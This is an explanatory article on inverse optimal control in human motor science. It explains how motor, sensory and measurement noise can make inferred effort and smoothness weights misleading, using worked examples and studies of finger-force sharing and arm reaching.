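# How motor noise, sensory error and measurement noise distort costs inferred from human movement

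## Inferring a cost from movement, and where noise enters

Inverse optimal control is a way to infer what a person is minimising from a recording of their movement. It assumes that people move to keep a total cost low, and that this cost is a weighted sum of terms such as target error, effort and jerkiness. The result is an inferred weight for each term. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, credit Kalman with the first study of the problem, for systems without randomness. Researchers have since applied the method to walking, table tennis and arm movements.

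Human movement is partly random because muscles do not produce exactly the force that the nervous system commands, and people are never quite sure where their own hand is. Motion-capture cameras add measurement errors. If a method does not account for these errors, they can distort the cost weights it infers.

### One reach, forwards and backwards

A person moving one hand 10 cm to a target in about a third of a second could speed up early or late, and could arrive gently or with a jolt. The forward problem is to find which of these possible movements has the lowest value of a given cost. In the inverse problem, the movement is known, and the aim is to find the cost that it would have minimized.

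Researchers in motor control long worked mostly forwards, guessing a cost, computing the best movement and comparing it with data. In *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011) point out that quite different guesses, such as minimizing the jerk of the hand (the rate at which its acceleration changes) or the change in joint torque, all predict nearly straight paths with a bell-shaped speed profile. Ordinary reaches to a point therefore hardly distinguish them. So they asked 20 people to close their eyes and touch a tall vertical bar at whatever height they liked, because the costs' predictions differ more for that task. Ten cameras recorded the arm 100 times a second over 2,000 movements. The inverse method, which infers the cost from the movement, returned a mixture of two costs, the mechanical work done by the joint torques and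 the squared acceleration of the joints. Berret and colleagues read this as evidence that people trade energy against smoothness.

Before fitting anything, they filtered out fluctuations above about 10 cycles a second and averaged the trajectories, as was normal practice. *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning* traces inverse optimal control to a tradition of noise-free models that explain average movements, while a separate tradition of stochastic models explains why repeated movements differ. Averaging removes much of the noise from the data, but it doesn't remove the effect of noise on how people plan their movements. Someone whose muscles are imprecise may plan a gentler movement for that reason, and their average movement will then be gentler too.

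### A linear model with a quadratic cost

Much of the later work starts from a model that Todorov (2005), in *Stochastic Optimal Control and Estimation Methods Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, set out and illustrated with exactly this kind of 10 cm reach. Todorov treats the hand as a 1 kg mass that slides along a line. The state, x, is the list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment: position, velocity, muscle force, an auxiliary quantity for the sluggishness of muscle, and the position of the target. The command, u, is the muscle activation that the nervous system tries to set, and it can change every 10 milliseconds. The dynamics give the next state from the present state and command. Without noise they are

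xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ

where A describes how the arm carries on by itself and B how the command pushes it.

The cost is quadratic, a weighted sum of squares. Todorov adds the squared distance from the target at the end of the movement, smaller terms for any velocity or force remaining then (the hand is supposed to stop), and the average squared command multiplied by 0.00001. How much that last term matters depends on the units. A steady command of 10 newtons adds 0.001 to the cost, as much as missing the target by about 3 cm.

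The general cost at each time step is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the matrix Q weights task error and the matrix R weights commands. When x and u are single numbers, the cost is qx² + ru², and r is the effort weight. A smoothness weight is the coefficient on squared acceleration, jerk or torque change. For example, *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* (Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet, 2025) uses five candidate costs for a two-joint arm. They include joint torque, which measures effort, and joint jerk and torque change, which measure smoothness.

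For a model of this kind the cheapest behaviour is a simple rule, u = −Lx. The actor multiplies the present deviation by a factor L, the feedback gain, and pushes the other way. A stripped-down case shows where L comes from. Let x be the distance of the hand from the target, let a command u shift the hand by exactly u, and let the actor look one step ahead. The cost is then

q(x + u)² + ru²

Setting its derivative with respect to u to zero gives q(x + u) + ru = 0, and hence

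u = −Lx, with L = q/(q + r)

If effort and error weigh the same, L is one half and the actor removes half of any deviation at each step. If effort weighs three times as much as error, L is a quarter. Calculating L from the weights is the forward problem. The inverse problem is to infer the weights from L, using the same formula rearranged as r/q = (1 − L)/L. An observer who sees the actor remove a quarter of each deviation therefore concludes that effort weighs three times as much as error.

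In this formula, the gain depends only on the weights. Todorov's equations show that this remains true when noise of constant size disturbs the hand, but when the noise grows with the command, the gain also depends on the noise. The effect of that noise can therefore be mistaken for a dislike of effort.

### Why only ratios of weights come back

The formula for L contains q and r only through their ratio. Multiplying both by ten does not change the actor's behaviour, so no recording of that behaviour can reveal the factor of ten. The same holds for the full matrices. For a cost that also has a separate weight on the final state, Yu, Ni and Jiang (2026) state in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* that multiplying all the matrices by the same positive factor does not change the gain. *3DIOC* (2024) calls this "scalar ambiguity".

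Researchers deal with it by fixing the scale by convention. Yu and colleagues make the diagonal entries of R add up to the number of commands. Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, make them add up to one. The simulations in *Body Mechanics, Optimality, and Sensory Feedback in the Human Control* simply set the effort weight to one and vary the accuracy weights. None of these choices affects the behaviour, but they do affect how a result reads. "This person cares more about effort" and "this person cares less about accuracy" can be the same finding under two conventions. (Maximum entropy models are an exception, since there the absolute size of the cost governs how random the actor's choices are.)

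Even with noiseless data, fixing the scale does not always leave a single answer. Jin and colleagues show that the data cannot determine more than m × n weights, the number of entries in a fixed linear rule with n state variables and m commands. The data also cannot locate a target in a direction that does not affect the cost. In the reaches to a bar, for example, if height does not affect the cost, there is no intended height to find. *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Tracking with Unknown Target States* (2024) derives the general result.

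### Four sources of variability

Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, separate two people who each have an inference problem. The actor has to work out where the hand is. The observer, usually an experimenter, has to work out what the actor wants. With both in the model, and with the random choice of command that Straub and colleagues add, one time step looks like this:

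- Choice: uₜ = −L x̂ₜ + random choice
- Movement: xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + execution noise
- Perception: yₜ = H xₜ + sensory noise
- Recording: oₜ = S xₜ + measurement noise

The symbol x̂ is the actor's estimate of the state, and the actor must rely on this estimate alone. The matrix H selects the parts of the state that the actor senses, and S selects the parts that the cameras capture. Cameras usually capture only position, so the observer has to reconstruct velocity and force. The observer also cannot see the actor's commands directly.

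Execution noise has a constant part and a signal-dependent part, which grows with the motor command. Todorov illustrates the signal-dependent part by noting that an arm stays still when resting on a table but often misses its target when moving. When people press against a fixed sensor, the standard deviation of the force grows in proportion to its mean. The causes are not entirely clear, but the random firing of neurons and the order in which the nervous system recruits motor units explain part of the effect.

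Sensory noise also grows with its signal. Errors in judging an object's position increase roughly in proportion to its distance from the centre of gaze. Todorov also adds noise to the actor's internal estimate, because people looking to one side of a stationary object never become completely sure of its position, however long they look.

Randomness in the choice of command is the hardest of the four to identify in the body. *The Effect of Sensory Uncertainty Due to Amblyopia (Lazy Eye)* lists command planning as a separate source of variability, between locating the target and driving the muscles. How much it contributes is in dispute. According to *Practice reduces task relevant variance modulation and forms nominal trajectory*, Churchland and colleagues traced at least 30% of behavioural variability to brain activity before the movement began, while van Beers and colleagues could explain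 the scatter of endpoints by execution noise. Many inverse methods nonetheless attribute all variability to the choice of command. Straub and colleagues object that this combines errors with quite different origins.

Measurement noise belongs to the equipment: cameras of limited precision, markers that slide on the skin.

### One error followed through three steps

The simplified actor from before, with L equal to one half, shows how differently these errors behave. The hand rests on the target, at position 0. A single error of 1 cm occurs at step 1, and no others follow. For now, the actor fully trusts its senses.

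| Error at step 1 | Hand at steps 1, 2, 3 (cm) | Recording at steps 1, 2, 3 (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Execution: the hand slips by 1 cm | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 |
| Sensory: the actor feels the hand 1 cm off target | 0, −0.5, −0.25 | 0, −0.5, −0.25 |
| Choice: the actor issues a stray command of 1 cm | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5 |
| Measurement: the camera is wrong by 1 cm | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

After the slip, the actor sees a real deviation and halves it at each step. The observer can calculate the gain directly from these corrections.

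The sensory error also moves the hand, because the actor responds to it. The hand is on target at step 1, but the actor "corrects" by half a centimetre, then undoes this deviation over the next steps. The observer sees the hand leave the target for no visible reason.

A stray command looks exactly like a slip one step later. Since the command is hidden, the observer cannot tell from a single recording which one occurred. Repeated movements may help, because signal-dependent noise is largest when commands are large. In the table, this noise appears only once the corrections begin, because a hand at rest needs no command. If the muscles carry out the first correction after the slip 20% too weakly, the hand gets to 0.6 cm instead of 0.5, and the actor must also correct the extra millimetre.

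Of the three kinds of error, only measurement error does not affect the hand's movement. The actor is unaware of it and so does not respond to it. But an observer who treats the recording as accurate sees the hand jump off the target and return all the way in one step, and mistakes this for a complete correction by the actor.

Real actors only partly trust each sensation. In Todorov's model, the actor predicts where the hand should be and shifts this estimate only part of the way towards each new sensation. This discounting reduces needless movement after a sensory error, but it also slows the correction of a real slip. Todorov's method of computing the best discount and the best gain together is still the usual one. However, Damiani, Anzai and colleagues found in *Stochastic Optimal Control and Estimation with Multiplicative and Internal Noise* that its assumption of unbiased estimates does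 not hold, and they improved the algorithm.

The literature uses "observation noise" for two rows of this table. Schultheis and colleagues use it for the error in what the actor senses, and Yu and colleagues use it for the error in what the observer records. Only the actor's error changes the movement, so a claim that a method is robust to observation noise is hard to interpret without knowing which error is meant. Calling the actor's error "sensory noise" and the observer's "measurement noise" avoids the confusion. Control engineers often call random disturbances of the state "process noise", which here means execution noise.

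### Three ways to estimate the weights

The quickest family of estimators minimises the optimality residual. At the movement that minimises the cost, the derivative of the cost is zero (with constraints, the corresponding requirements are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker, or KKT, conditions). The observer inserts the recorded movement into these conditions and picks the weights for which it violates them least. In the simplified case, the residual is q(x + u) + ru. A recorded deviation of 1 with a command of −0.5 gives 0.5q − 0.5r, which is zero when the two weights are equal. The observer does not have to solve a control problem, but the method treats the recording as the true movement, and Bečanović and colleagues warn that even very small amounts of noise can change the answer completely.

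Bilevel methods match whole trajectories. An inner loop computes the optimal movement for a trial set of cost weights, and an outer loop adjusts the weights until that movement is as close as possible to the recorded one. This is slow because each new set of weights requires solving the control problem again. In *Bi-Level-Based Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control*, Karg, Hess and colleagues (2023) match both the average and the spread of repeated movements, and estimate the sizes of the noise along with the weights. Their earlier algorithm for this took nearly a day on a standard computer; the new one was about 33 times faster in a simulated example.

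Likelihood methods instead evaluate each trial set of weights by how probable it makes the recorded movement. The observer needs an explicit model of the noise to calculate this probability, and then chooses the weights that maximize it. Schultheis and colleagues and Straub and colleagues both use this approach. The calculation has to cover everything the actor might have believed at each moment, because the actor's commands depended on those beliefs and the observer cannot see them.

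Dahmani, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient based Bilevel for Inverse Optimal Control, a Riemannian approach*, describe several inverse methods as different ways of projecting a recorded movement onto the set of movements that are optimal for some cost in the model. If a recording were already in that set, every method would leave it unchanged, and the choice of method would hardly matter. Real recordings are never in the set, because of noise in the body and error in the measurement, so the methods give different cost weights.

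Noise also affects the movement itself, before anyone records it. A person whose large commands are imprecise has a reason to avoid them, and Todorov notes that the effort weight and signal-dependent noise both penalise large commands. A high effort or smoothness weight might therefore reflect a real preference, errors in the data, or sensible caution in response to motor noise.

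## Why signal-dependent motor noise looks like a dislike of effort

An observer whose model omits motor noise can explain small commands only by a dislike of effort, even if the actor keeps them small partly because larger commands are less accurate. For a single command, the inferred effort weight is therefore too high, and a simple formula gives the error. The error changes from step to step over a longer movement, and a model with one fixed effort weight can then give a value that is too low. The numbers in the worked examples are invented for illustration.

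### A single command

Take the simplified actor again, whose hand is at a distance x from the target and who moves it with one command u. Suppose the muscles now add a random error with mean zero and standard deviation k|u|. If k is 0.3, a command to move 10 cm typically misses by about 3 cm. The expected square of a random quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance, so the expected cost of the final error is

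q(x + u)² + qk²u²

Adding the effort cost ru² gives

q(x + u)² + (r + qk²)u²

An actor with perfectly precise muscles and an effort weight of r + qk² would have this same cost. Both actors therefore choose the same command, u = −Lx, with L = q/(q + r + qk²). An observer who infers the effort weight from L but ignores the noise gets r + qk², the apparent effort weight, instead of r.

With q = 1, r = 0.01 and k = 0.3, the apparent effort weight is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, which is ten times the true weight. The gain changes much less, falling only from 0.99 to 0.91. When the effort weight is small, actors correct nearly the whole deviation, so a small change in the gain corresponds to a large relative change in the weight. If r were 1, the same noise would raise the apparent weight only to 1.09.

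The distortion also depends heavily on k, and published models use very different values. Todorov sets the noise in each 10-millisecond command of the reaching model to 50% of the command. In one of their arm simulations, Harris and Wolpert assume 1% for the whole pool of motor neurons. With k at 1%, the one-step formula would add 0.0001 to the effort weight.

Todorov (2002), in *Cosine Tuning Minimizes Motor Errors*, does a very similar calculation for someone pressing steadily on a sensor. If the standard deviation of the force is a times its mean, the best way to produce a force of μ is to aim for μ/(1 + a²), which is slightly too weak. (People did press too weakly, by more than this predicts, and Todorov thinks a real cost of effort is the likeliest reason.)

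The same paper extends the calculation to many muscles that pull in different directions, and adds a penalty on squared muscle activity. The noise coefficient and the effort weight then affect the best division of work between muscles only through their sum. For example, splitting a force equally between two identical muscles, instead of using one, halves the sum of the squared activations. It also halves the variance of the total force if the muscles' errors are independent. Someone who spreads the load could therefore be avoiding either noise or effort. *Dissociating Variability and Effort as Determinants of Coordination* raises this problem about earlier work on the wrist, which used a cost on squared commands to explain how muscles share work but could not identify the source of that cost.

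### Several commands in a row

In a longer movement, the actor can correct an error in one command with the next. How much an error matters then depends on when it happens. The cost-to-go matrix S expresses this: if the next state is x, the cost that the actor expects from there to the end is xᵀSx plus a constant. For an actor who sees the state exactly, Todorov derives the gain

L = (R + BᵀSB + Σ CᵢᵀSCᵢ)⁻¹ BᵀSA

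The matrices Cᵢ describe how the noise grows with the command. If there is one command and its noise has standard deviation k|u|, there is a single matrix, C = kB. The noise term is added to R, so it restrains commands just as an effort weight does, but it also contains S and so changes over time. (Noise of constant size drops out, because it affects only the constant part of the expected cost.)

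Control engineers use the same formula to account for their own uncertainty about a system. In *Robust Learning-Based Control via Bootstrapped Multiplicative Noise* (2020), the random variation in A and B represents this uncertainty, and the gain depends explicitly on it. By the same mathematics, a person unsure how strongly their arm will respond could look as reluctant to make an effort as a person with noisy muscles.

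The simplest example has A = B = 1 and a cost on position only at the end. The gain at each step is then

L = S/(r + k²S + S)

and the value of S for the step before is S(1 − L). Starting at the end with S = 1, and keeping r = 0.01 and k = 0.3, the last three steps are:

| Step | S | Apparent effort weight, r + k²S | Gain with noise | Gain without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 1 | 0.100 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
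| Second to last | 0.091 | 0.018 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Third to last | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

The true effort weight is 0.01 throughout. The apparent weight is highest at the last step because an error made there cannot be corrected. Earlier errors are easy to correct, so noise adds little to the apparent weight at those steps.

A noise-free model can reproduce the noisy actor's gains exactly if its effort weight varies over time, taking the value of the apparent weight in the table at each of the three steps. This works because S follows the same recursion in both models once the gains agree. A constant effort weight r cannot reproduce the gains. Without noise, it gives gains of 1/(1 + r), 1/(2 + r) and 1/(3 + r), counting back from the last step, so the second-to-last gain is never above one half, while the noisy actor's is 0.83.

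This high early gain is perhaps surprising in an actor who is supposed to look averse to effort. If the hand starts 10 cm from the target, the actor without noise issues three equal commands of 3.3 cm. The noisy actor's commands are on average 5.7, 3.6 and 0.6 cm, because it is better to cover most of the distance while there is still time to correct errors and leave little for the final command. These average commands require more effort than the equal ones, with a sum of squares, the cost's measure of effort, of 46 rather than 33.

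The constant weight an observer infers thus depends on which part of the behaviour the model has to match. The noisy actor stops on average 0.065 cm short of the target, and a noise-free model needs a weight of about 0.02, twice the true value, to match that. If the observer instead fits all three gains by least squares and rules out negative weights, the best weight is zero, as though the actor did not mind effort. Noise always raises the apparent weight at a given step, but not always the constant weight that best fits a whole movement.

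Simulations of more realistic tasks also suggest that noise and effort are only partly interchangeable. Todorov reports that both make the reaching hand stop short on average, but that the effort weight has a much stronger effect. They also differ when a task leaves some freedom, as when several combinations of joint angles put the hand in the same place. The best strategy is then to correct only the deviations that affect the task. In Todorov and Jordan's simulations, this selective correction depended on the noise and weakened when they raised the effort weight.

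Schultheis and colleagues measured how much leaving out signal-dependent noise distorts the weights inferred from a simulated reach. They generated movements from Todorov's model and then tried to recover its weights on effort, final velocity and final force. The typical error on a logarithmic scale was 0.027 when the model used for inference included the noise and 1.766 when it did not. These figures give the size of the error but not its direction, so they don't show whether the effort weight came out too high.

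The formula for the apparent effort weight also requires a quadratic cost. If the penalty for large misses grows more slowly than the square of the error, for instance, noise no longer acts as a fixed extra weight on squared commands. *Exact Analytic Solutions for Optimal Control Problems Under Multiplicative Noise* (2011) solves a one-dimensional problem for arbitrary cost functions, in the limit where the penalty on commands approaches zero. When noise grows with the command, the best behaviour depends on global features of the cost function, unlike in the standard linear-quadratic analysis.

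### Smooth movement without a smoothness term

Noise can also look like a preference for smoothness. In 1998, Harris and Wolpert proposed in *Nature* that people choose the eye or arm movement whose final position varies least across repetitions. Their cost has no term for jerk, torque change or effort. They assumed only that the noise in a command grows in proportion to the command's size.

In their linear models, the command uᵢ at step i passes through sluggish muscle before it moves the eye or arm. Let gᵢ be the distance by which one unit of command at that step will have shifted the final position. The average final position is then the starting contribution plus the sum of all gᵢuᵢ, and its variance is

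k² Σ gᵢ²uᵢ²

Harris and Wolpert required the average movement to reach the target at a set time and stay there. Among the command sequences that do this, they looked for the one with the least variance, added up over a short period after arrival. (A hand that arrives with some velocity left over will drift off the target, so the variance at a single moment is not enough.)

The variance formula is a weighted sum of squared commands, which is also the form of an effort cost. However, its weights come from the mechanics of the body and the timing of each command, not from a preference. The factor k² multiplies the whole sum, so for a movement of fixed duration the noise level affects how far people miss but not which trajectory is best.

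The best trajectory is smooth because abrupt changes require large commands, and large commands are noisy. Harris and Wolpert compared their minimum-variance solution with "bang-bang" control for turning the eye by 10 degrees in 50 milliseconds. Bang-bang control pushes as hard as possible in one direction and then in the other, which is the fastest way to move a linear system. The eye arrived at the same time with both methods, but with the minimum-variance solution it was less variable afterwards, and its speed rose and fell symmetrically, as it does in real eye movements of that size. For larger movements, the model predicted a longer slowing-down phase, which people also show.

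For a simple arm, the model produced the familiar bell-shaped speed profile. Doubling or halving the arm's inertia, viscosity or muscle response time barely changed this shape. A two-joint version produced gently curved hand paths and slowed at the tight bends when drawing ellipses. The model also reproduced Fitts's law, the finding that movements take longer when the target is smaller or farther away.

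Motor noise looks like a dislike of effort only if it grows with the command. If the noise had a constant size, errors would accumulate over time, and the fastest movement would be the most accurate. Todorov found the same in the reaching model. With signal-dependent noise, slower reaches ended more accurately, as they do in people, but with constant noise of similar average size they ended less accurately.

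Todorov objected that the original theory plans the whole command sequence in advance without using feedback, which is reasonable for very fast movements but wasteful for longer ones. Todorov's own model, which corrects errors during the movement, also has no smoothness term, and its average reaches closely resemble human ones. *The minimum endpoint variance trajectory depends on the profile of the signal-dependent noise* (Iguchi, Sakaguchi and Ishida, 2005) adds the caveat that the trajectory that minimizes endpoint variance depends on how the noise grows with the command. In the formula above, if the variance grew in proportion to the size of the command instead of its square, the sum would contain |uᵢ| in place of uᵢ², and a different trajectory could be best.

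A positive smoothness weight from inverse optimal control is therefore weak evidence that people value smoothness. Suppose an observer fits a noise-free model with several possible costs, such as energy, jerk and torque change, to the reaches of a minimum-variance actor. Todorov recounts that penalizing energy or duration alone did not give realistic speed profiles in earlier noise-free models, so a smoothness cost seemed necessary. For the same reason, the fit will probably give weight to jerk or torque change, although the actor cares about neither.

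Harris and Wolpert also argued that their explanation was more plausible. Nobody had explained what advantage smoothness would bring, or how the nervous system would calculate jerk and add it up over a movement. But people can see or feel where a movement ends, and could learn from repetition which movements end most accurately. These arguments do not rule out a separate preference for smoothness.

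Both explanations are still in use. The review *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025) lists minimum jerk and minimum torque change alongside models based on signal-dependent noise, which it credits with explaining eye and arm movements by a single cost. *Invariant properties of upper limb movement trajectory control* starts from the older idea that smooth trajectories reflect an optimisation inside the motor system, and treats minimum jerk as the foundational theory. Under minimum jerk, speed peaks exactly halfway through a reach, at 1.875 times its average. Measuring a speed profile close to this does not show why the movement has that shape.

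A recent result may show the effect of noise on an inferred cost more directly. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) infers cost weights that can change during a human reach. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the machine learning name for much the same problem.) Joint acceleration was the dominant cost, and its weight rose at the start and end of the movement. Time-varying weights reconstructed the movements much more accurately than constant weights did. The paper links the penalty on large accelerations to reducing signal-dependent noise, and the rise at the end to stabilising the hand at the target.

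The three-step example would predict a late rise, since errors near the end are the hardest to correct. It does not predict the rise at the start, and a weight on acceleration is not the same as a weight on commands. Noise could therefore be a cause of the changing weights, but a real preference that changes during the movement could produce the same pattern. The same doubt applies to the reaches to a bar, where Berret and colleagues inferred a mixture of mechanical work and squared joint acceleration. Some of the apparent preference for smoothness could be a way of staying accurate.

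### Scatter and caution

Motor noise affects a recording in two ways. It causes random-looking scatter, because the muscles do not carry out the same command in the same way each time a movement is repeated. It also causes caution, a change the actor makes to the plan because scatter hurts performance. Caution does not look random, and it is present in every repetition, including one that happens to go perfectly.

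The single-command example separates signal-dependent motor noise from a dislike of effort. The actors below start 10 cm from the target, and k is 0.3 for those with noise. An observer averages many reaches and fits a noise-free model to the average.

| Actor | Average shortfall (cm) | Scatter, standard deviation (cm) | Inferred effort weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.01, no noise | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
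| r = 0.01, noise, but plans as if there were none | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.01 |
| r = 0.01, noise, and plans for it | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.10 |
| r = 0.10, no noise | 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 |

Scatter alone does not bias this estimate. The actor who ignores the noise misses by 3 cm on a typical reach, but the errors cancel in the average and the observer gets the right weight. The error in the weight comes entirely from the caution of an actor who plans for the noise. This planning is rational, since it lowers the expected total cost from 9.8 to 9.1, but it makes the actor's average reach identical to that of a precise actor who dislikes effort ten times as much. The two actors differ only in their scatter, which averaging removes. A robot with precise motors that copies this caution from a person with noisy muscles gains nothing from it.

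An observer therefore cannot solve the problem just by adding randomness to the model. Schultheis and colleagues tried this with their simulated reaches, giving the observer's model constant noise that matched the average size of the true noise. The typical error in the weights fell from 1.766 to 0.702, still far above the 0.027 they reached with signal-dependent noise. Constant noise lets the model produce scatter, but it gives the actor no reason to be cautious about large commands. It also puts too much scatter early in the movement, so the missing caution may not account for all of the remaining error.

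If the observer keeps the individual reaches, their scatter provides an estimate of k, and in the one-step case the observer can correct the apparent effort weight by subtracting k². The noisy actor who plans for the noise has a scatter of 2.7 cm for an average command of 9.1 cm, which gives k = 0.3. Subtracting k² = 0.09 from the apparent weight of 0.10 leaves the true 0.01. Because this is a small difference between two larger numbers, it is sensitive to small errors in k. An observer who estimated k as 0.32 would subtract 0.102 and conclude that the effort weight was slightly negative.

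The subtraction also works only if people know how noisy they are. A person's caution depends on the noise they expect, which may differ from the actual muscle noise that determines their scatter. Todorov mentions that people may also press too weakly on a force sensor because their internal estimate of the noise is inaccurate. Someone who overestimates their noise will be more cautious than their scatter justifies, and the excess caution will still look like a dislike of effort after the correction.

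## Experiments that separate effort from the avoidance of noise

Letting people divide a task between two parts of the body, one noisier than the other, separates effort from the avoidance of noise more reliably than subtracting an estimate of the noise. Someone who wants to avoid noise will rely more on the steadier part, which someone who only wants to avoid effort has no reason to do.

### Sharing a force between two fingers

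In *Dissociating Variability and Effort as Determinants of Coordination*, O'Sullivan, Burdet and Diedrichsen (2009) asked 15 healthy students to press on two force sensors, using the index or little finger of each hand. A line on a screen showed the sum of the two forces, which the students had to hold at 4, 8, 12 or 16 newtons for seven seconds. A smaller mean squared error earned more points. The students could divide the force between the fingers as they liked.

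In separate blocks, each student pressed with one finger at a time at several force levels. The slope of the force's standard deviation against its mean gave the noise coefficient k for that finger. On average, k was 0.82% for the right index finger and 1.61% for the left little finger, with the other two fingers in between. The researchers also measured each finger's maximum force, which was about 37 N for the right index finger and 18 N for the left little finger.

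Their cost function for two fingers with commands u₁ and u₂, actual forces x₁ and x₂, maximum forces M₁ and M₂ and a target g is

q E[(x₁ + x₂ − g)²] + r(u₁² + u₂²) + s(u₁²/M₁² + u₂²/M₂²)

where E is the average over the noise. The weight q applies to squared error, r to absolute effort and s to effort relative to the finger's strength. If the two fingers' errors are independent, noise adds qk₁²u₁² + qk₂²u₂² to the cost, as in the single-command example. Each finger then has its own apparent effort weight,

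a₁ = r + s/M₁² + qk₁²

and likewise for a₂. The best share for finger 1 is a₂/(a₁ + a₂). Putting the group averages into this formula gives the following predictions for the right index finger when it works with the left little finger:

| What the actor minimises | Share of the right index finger |
|---|---|
| Squared error only | 79% |
| Absolute effort only | 50% |
| Relative effort only | 81% |

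Avoiding absolute effort predicts a distinctive pattern of sharing between fingers, but avoiding noise and avoiding relative effort predict almost the same pattern, because stronger fingers also tend to be steadier. The experiment could still separate these two because the relationship was loose (a correlation of −0.48), and some weak fingers were fairly accurate.

The students did press harder with the index finger than with the little finger, but they shared the force much more evenly than squared error alone predicted. O'Sullivan and colleagues then fitted all three terms, with weights that added up to 1 and were scaled so that equal weights meant equal influence. Absolute effort had the largest weight at every force level. Variability contributed only about 13% of the total, and effort the rest. The researchers were surprised, because the points depended only on squared error. Still,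 the model with all three terms explained the data better than the one without variability, even after a correction for its extra parameter. They concluded that people minimise both effort and variability, but mainly effort.

Because of the scaling, the 13% is the average share of the apparent effort weight that comes from noise. An observer who ignored the noise would therefore overestimate the effort weight by about 15% (0.13 divided by 0.87). The share is small because the fingers are steady. When k is 1.3%, k² is less than 0.0002, so even a large weight on error gives little reason to be cautious. The small share therefore does not mean that the students cared little about accuracy. If their fingers were five times as noisy and their preferences stayed the same, noise would account for 79% of the apparent effort weight. We therefore can't simply apply the 13% to reaching, where the noise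 may be much larger.

The total force alone would not have been enough to reveal the effort weight. The fitted model predicted that the students would press only 0.065% too weakly, while their average shortfall varied between students with a standard deviation of 0.34%. The way they shared the force was more informative because they could change it without missing the target and with little loss of accuracy. The researchers estimated that the chosen sharing raised the standard deviation of the total force by 7.2% compared with the best possible sharing.

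The formula assumes that people choose a command and don't adjust it, but the students could see and correct their errors. When O'Sullivan and colleagues added delayed visual feedback to a simulation, the average sharing stayed the same. They also checked whether the two fingers' noise was independent. The forces had a correlation of −0.28 in the sharing task, but corrections could produce this because one finger can compensate for the other. When four other people had to hold each finger at its own target, the correlation was close to zero.

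The meaning of the effort term is less clear. The model calculates effort from the motor commands alone, but Ganesh, Osu and Naito (2013) found in *Feeling the force* that when people share a force, they also judge their effort by touch signals from the task. Some of the weight on absolute effort could therefore reflect how the pressing feels.

### Larger forces

Kolossiatis, Charalambous and Burdet (2016), in *How Variability and Effort Determine Coordination at Large Forces*, ran a similar experiment with 14 people and total forces of up to 28 N. This time the screen also showed each finger's force. They focused their analysis on the left little finger and the right index finger, the pair that differed most in performance.

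At low forces, the results agreed with the earlier experiment, in which, by the paper's summary, absolute effort had a weight of over 70% and each of the other terms had less than 15%. At higher forces, relative effort became more important, and from about 20 N it mattered as much as absolute effort. The weight on noise was generally small at all force levels.

Kolossiatis and colleagues call the role of noise at large forces negligible. But when they pooled all force levels, their full model fitted much better than the same model without the noise term, with average log-likelihoods of 1,265 and 1,195. A model with noise alone fitted worse than a model with either kind of effort alone. Both experiments therefore indicate that people take some account of noise, but that effort has more influence on how they share a force.

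It is less certain that people's preferences changed at large forces. The left little finger could hold only 12.7 N on average, so the average participant could not have split 26 N equally. The cost function has no upper limit on force, and fitting it to people near their limit could make them look more averse to relative effort. With fixed weights and noise proportional to force, the function also predicts the same sharing at every force level, but in the 2009 experiment people shared small forces more evenly than large ones. O'Sullivan and colleagues attributed this to the noise, which was higher at small forces than strict proportionality would imply and so depended less on the command.

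### Costs inferred from reaching without a noise model

Studies of reaching have mostly inferred costs without measuring noise separately. Berret and colleagues had 20 participants reach to a bar from five starting arm postures, 20 times from each. They fitted a weighted sum of eight candidate costs to each person's average movements, using a bilevel method that solved about 10,000 forward problems in total. The candidates included mechanical energy, torque, neural effort and several kinds of smoothness. They left out stochastic models because all the costs had to fit into one deterministic framework.

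On average, mechanical energy made up about 40% of the total cost of the movement, and joint smoothness about 35%. These shares are not the same as the weights, which depend on each term's units. For 15 of the 20 people, the cost was clearly a mixture of the two. From two of the starting postures, joint smoothness alone predicted that the hand's path would curve in the wrong direction, while energy alone predicted that it would curve in the right direction but too much.

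The method assigned no weight to energy for the two most variable people, whose fits were among the worst. One of them touched points all over the bar, and the other became much more variable halfway through the experiment. Berret and colleagues took this as a sign that the two were minimising a different cost. But the average of reaches to many different heights may be a movement that the person never planned, so a cost inferred from that average is hard to interpret.

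Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later used the same recordings from two of the participants and let the weights of seven candidate costs change during the reach. They divided each reach into six or eight segments, each with its own weights, and fitted these to ten reaches per posture from one person. The average error in the predicted joint angles fell from 10.4 degrees with constant weights to 6.4 degrees with six segments and 5.6 with eight. For the other person's reaches, the errors were 11.5, 7.9 and 8.2 degrees, so eight segments did no better than six. Joint acceleration had the dominant weight at the start and end of the movement, and energy played only a marginal role.

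The same researchers extended the analysis to 15 people in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), with a new set of weights roughly every two time steps. When they fitted each person and posture separately, the average error was 9.6 degrees, compared with 15.4 for constant weights from Berret and colleagues' approach. Changing the weights may not explain all of this improvement, because Berret and colleagues had matched the path of the hand, not the joint angles compared here. The newer method had also already reached 10.4 degrees with constant weights for the one person in the 2025 paper.

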